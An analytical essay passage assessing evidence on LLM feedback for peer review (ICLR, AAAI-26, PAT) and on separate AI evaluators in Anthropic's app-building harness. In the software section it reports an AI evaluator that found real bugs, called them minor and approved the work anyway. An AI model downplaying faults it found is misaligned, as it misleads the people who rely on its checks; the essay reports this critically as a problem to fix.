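In a blind comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is the trial's most direct evidence about quality, and it relies on human judgment rather than a model's scores. But the sample included only updated reviews where the reviewer had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. The result therefore shows that reviews usually improved when reviewers took most of the advice, not that feedback improved 89% of all reviews.

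The raters also did not compare any reviews from the control group, where 2,103 reviewers made changes without any feedback. Some of those reviews presumably improved too.

Length is another complication, since hiding the order of two versions doesn't hide which is longer. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging peer reviews were biased towards long ones. A later trial at the ICML 2026 conference, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that length still matters. Reviews written under a rule that allowed limited LLM use were 5.5 to 7% longer than those written under a complete ban, and the people overseeing the process rated them slightly higher. The extra length explained part of the difference in ratings.

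#### Discussion between authors and reviewers

Authors' replies were 6% longer when the review had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to change a score during the discussion (31.7% compared with 30.6%), but average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies and more frequent score changes as greater engagement. That may be right, but a reviewer who asks for more will get a longer reply even if the requests aren't useful.

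### What the randomisation leaves open

The trial selected reviews at random, so the differences in the table are effects of offering the feedback. They combine the effects of everything involved, including the generators, the critic, the tests and a message from the conference. The trial never ran without the critic or the tests, so it can't show whether either of them helped.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of being reminded to look at the review again. As with the diagram edits, part of the improvement may have come from asking for another attempt. A third group of reviewers who received only a general request to check for vague comments would have shown how much of the effect came from the reminder.

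The trial could have tested the critic without extra reviewers by leaving it out for half of the reviews that received feedback. Each group would have had about 9,500 reviews, enough to detect a difference of roughly 2 percentage points in the update rate. Experts could then have checked a small sample of comments from each group against the papers to see whether the critic made the feedback more accurate.

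Some evidence suggests that faulty comments reached reviewers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026). One said that the feedback had misidentified the action their review recommended and suggested unhelpful additions. Another found the requests for more actionable comments redundant. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, reviewers rated the feedback 4.51 on average for relevance and 3.88 for being constructive. About a quarter agreed that some of it was inappropriate.

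These reviewers weren't typical. They volunteered through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and 57% said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to fix or because they trusted their first judgement more.

### What later conferences did

ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process describes other automatic checks but doesn't mention the feedback agent. One check looked for references to papers that don't exist. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so the conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. A high false-rejection rate is acceptable in a verifier when people check every rejection, but it takes up more of their time.

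*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 wrote complete reviews of 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference. The model examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, critiqued the draft against the paper and revised it once. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and supplemented the human reviews.

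A different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then looked for problems such as offensive language, possible bias and missing sections, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. Because o4-mini never received the paper, it couldn't check whether the criticisms were true. As at ICLR, the model that had written the text did the main check on its accuracy. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, however, Biswas and colleagues found only one faulty citation, which gave the wrong venue for a real paper.

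They also planted 783 errors in published papers to see how many the system would catch. According to an LLM judge, a single prompt caught 42.9% and the full system caught 63.9%. The stage designed for each type of error caught 61.4% by itself, so most of the gain seems to have come from the five specialised stages. For errors about a paper's significance, the specialised stage caught 53.2% but the final review caught only 44.8%, so some correct criticisms disappeared when the system compiled, critiqued or revised the review. The experiment didn't test the critique step separately, so it's unclear at which step this happened.

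In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and participation was voluntary.

Other conferences have used Google's Paper Assistant Tool to give authors feedback before submission. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, describe the version used at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, which combined several lines of reasoning and evaluation to reduce false statements. Some false statements remained, but the authors were experts who could recognise and ignore them, which a first-semester student usually can't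 do. According to NeurIPS (2026), the version for its own authors has better search and other tools for checking facts.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad et al.) reports that about 4,500 papers received feedback from PAT. Of 869 survey respondents, 92.1% said they would use it again, and 35.4% of those with theoretical papers said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. PAT's builders and the conference's organisers wrote the retrospective. Finding a real gap in a proof is valuable however the feedback was produced, but there was no control group, so the survey can't show what a simpler system would have found.

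Kim and colleagues describe a better comparison now under way, a NeurIPS 2026 experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work with no LLM, with open-ended LLM help, or with structured LLM help. The results should show which kind of help works best, but none of the three conditions isolates the effect of a verifier.

### Separate evaluators in software development

Developers of AI agents have described similar loops for building software, a task where the verifier can try out the product. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes one such system at Anthropic in detail. It is an engineer's report on a series of builds, without a control group or blinded ratings, and Claude models seem to have served as both generator and verifier.

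For web page design, the evaluator opened each page in a browser, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started a new one, for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose before levelling off, and the designs tended to get more complicated, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. This resembles the results for essays and farming advice, and it is another reason to keep earlier versions.

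The first designs were better than those from a model without the criteria, even before the evaluator had commented. The generator's prompt contained the same criteria, so part of the improvement came from better instructions. A phrase in the criteria comparing the best designs to museum pieces also made many of the pages look more alike.

For complete applications, the system used a minimum rule. Before the generator wrote code for a part, it and the evaluator jointly set criteria for what the finished part should do. One part, a level editor for a game, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program to check whether it met them. The designer of a feedback system could similarly write specific checks for each assignment before any student submits an answer.

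A separate evaluator was still too lenient at first. It would identify a real problem, describe it as minor and approve the work. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its prompt. After several rounds its judgements seemed reasonable, though it still missed some bugs. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work. The account doesn't include error rates before and after these changes, so it's unclear how many good results the stricter evaluator rejected.

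In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a program for making video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input, while the full system's game worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator may account for much of the improvement, but the full system also had a planner that expanded a one-sentence request into a list of 16 features. With only one run of each and such different budgets, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

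The evaluator was less useful with a stronger generator. It found important faults throughout the work when the generator was Claude Opus 4.5. After switching to Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluator to the end of the build and found it an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably. It still helped on harder tasks. In a music program, for example, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. But it couldn't hear the music, so its critiques did little to improve how the songs sounded.
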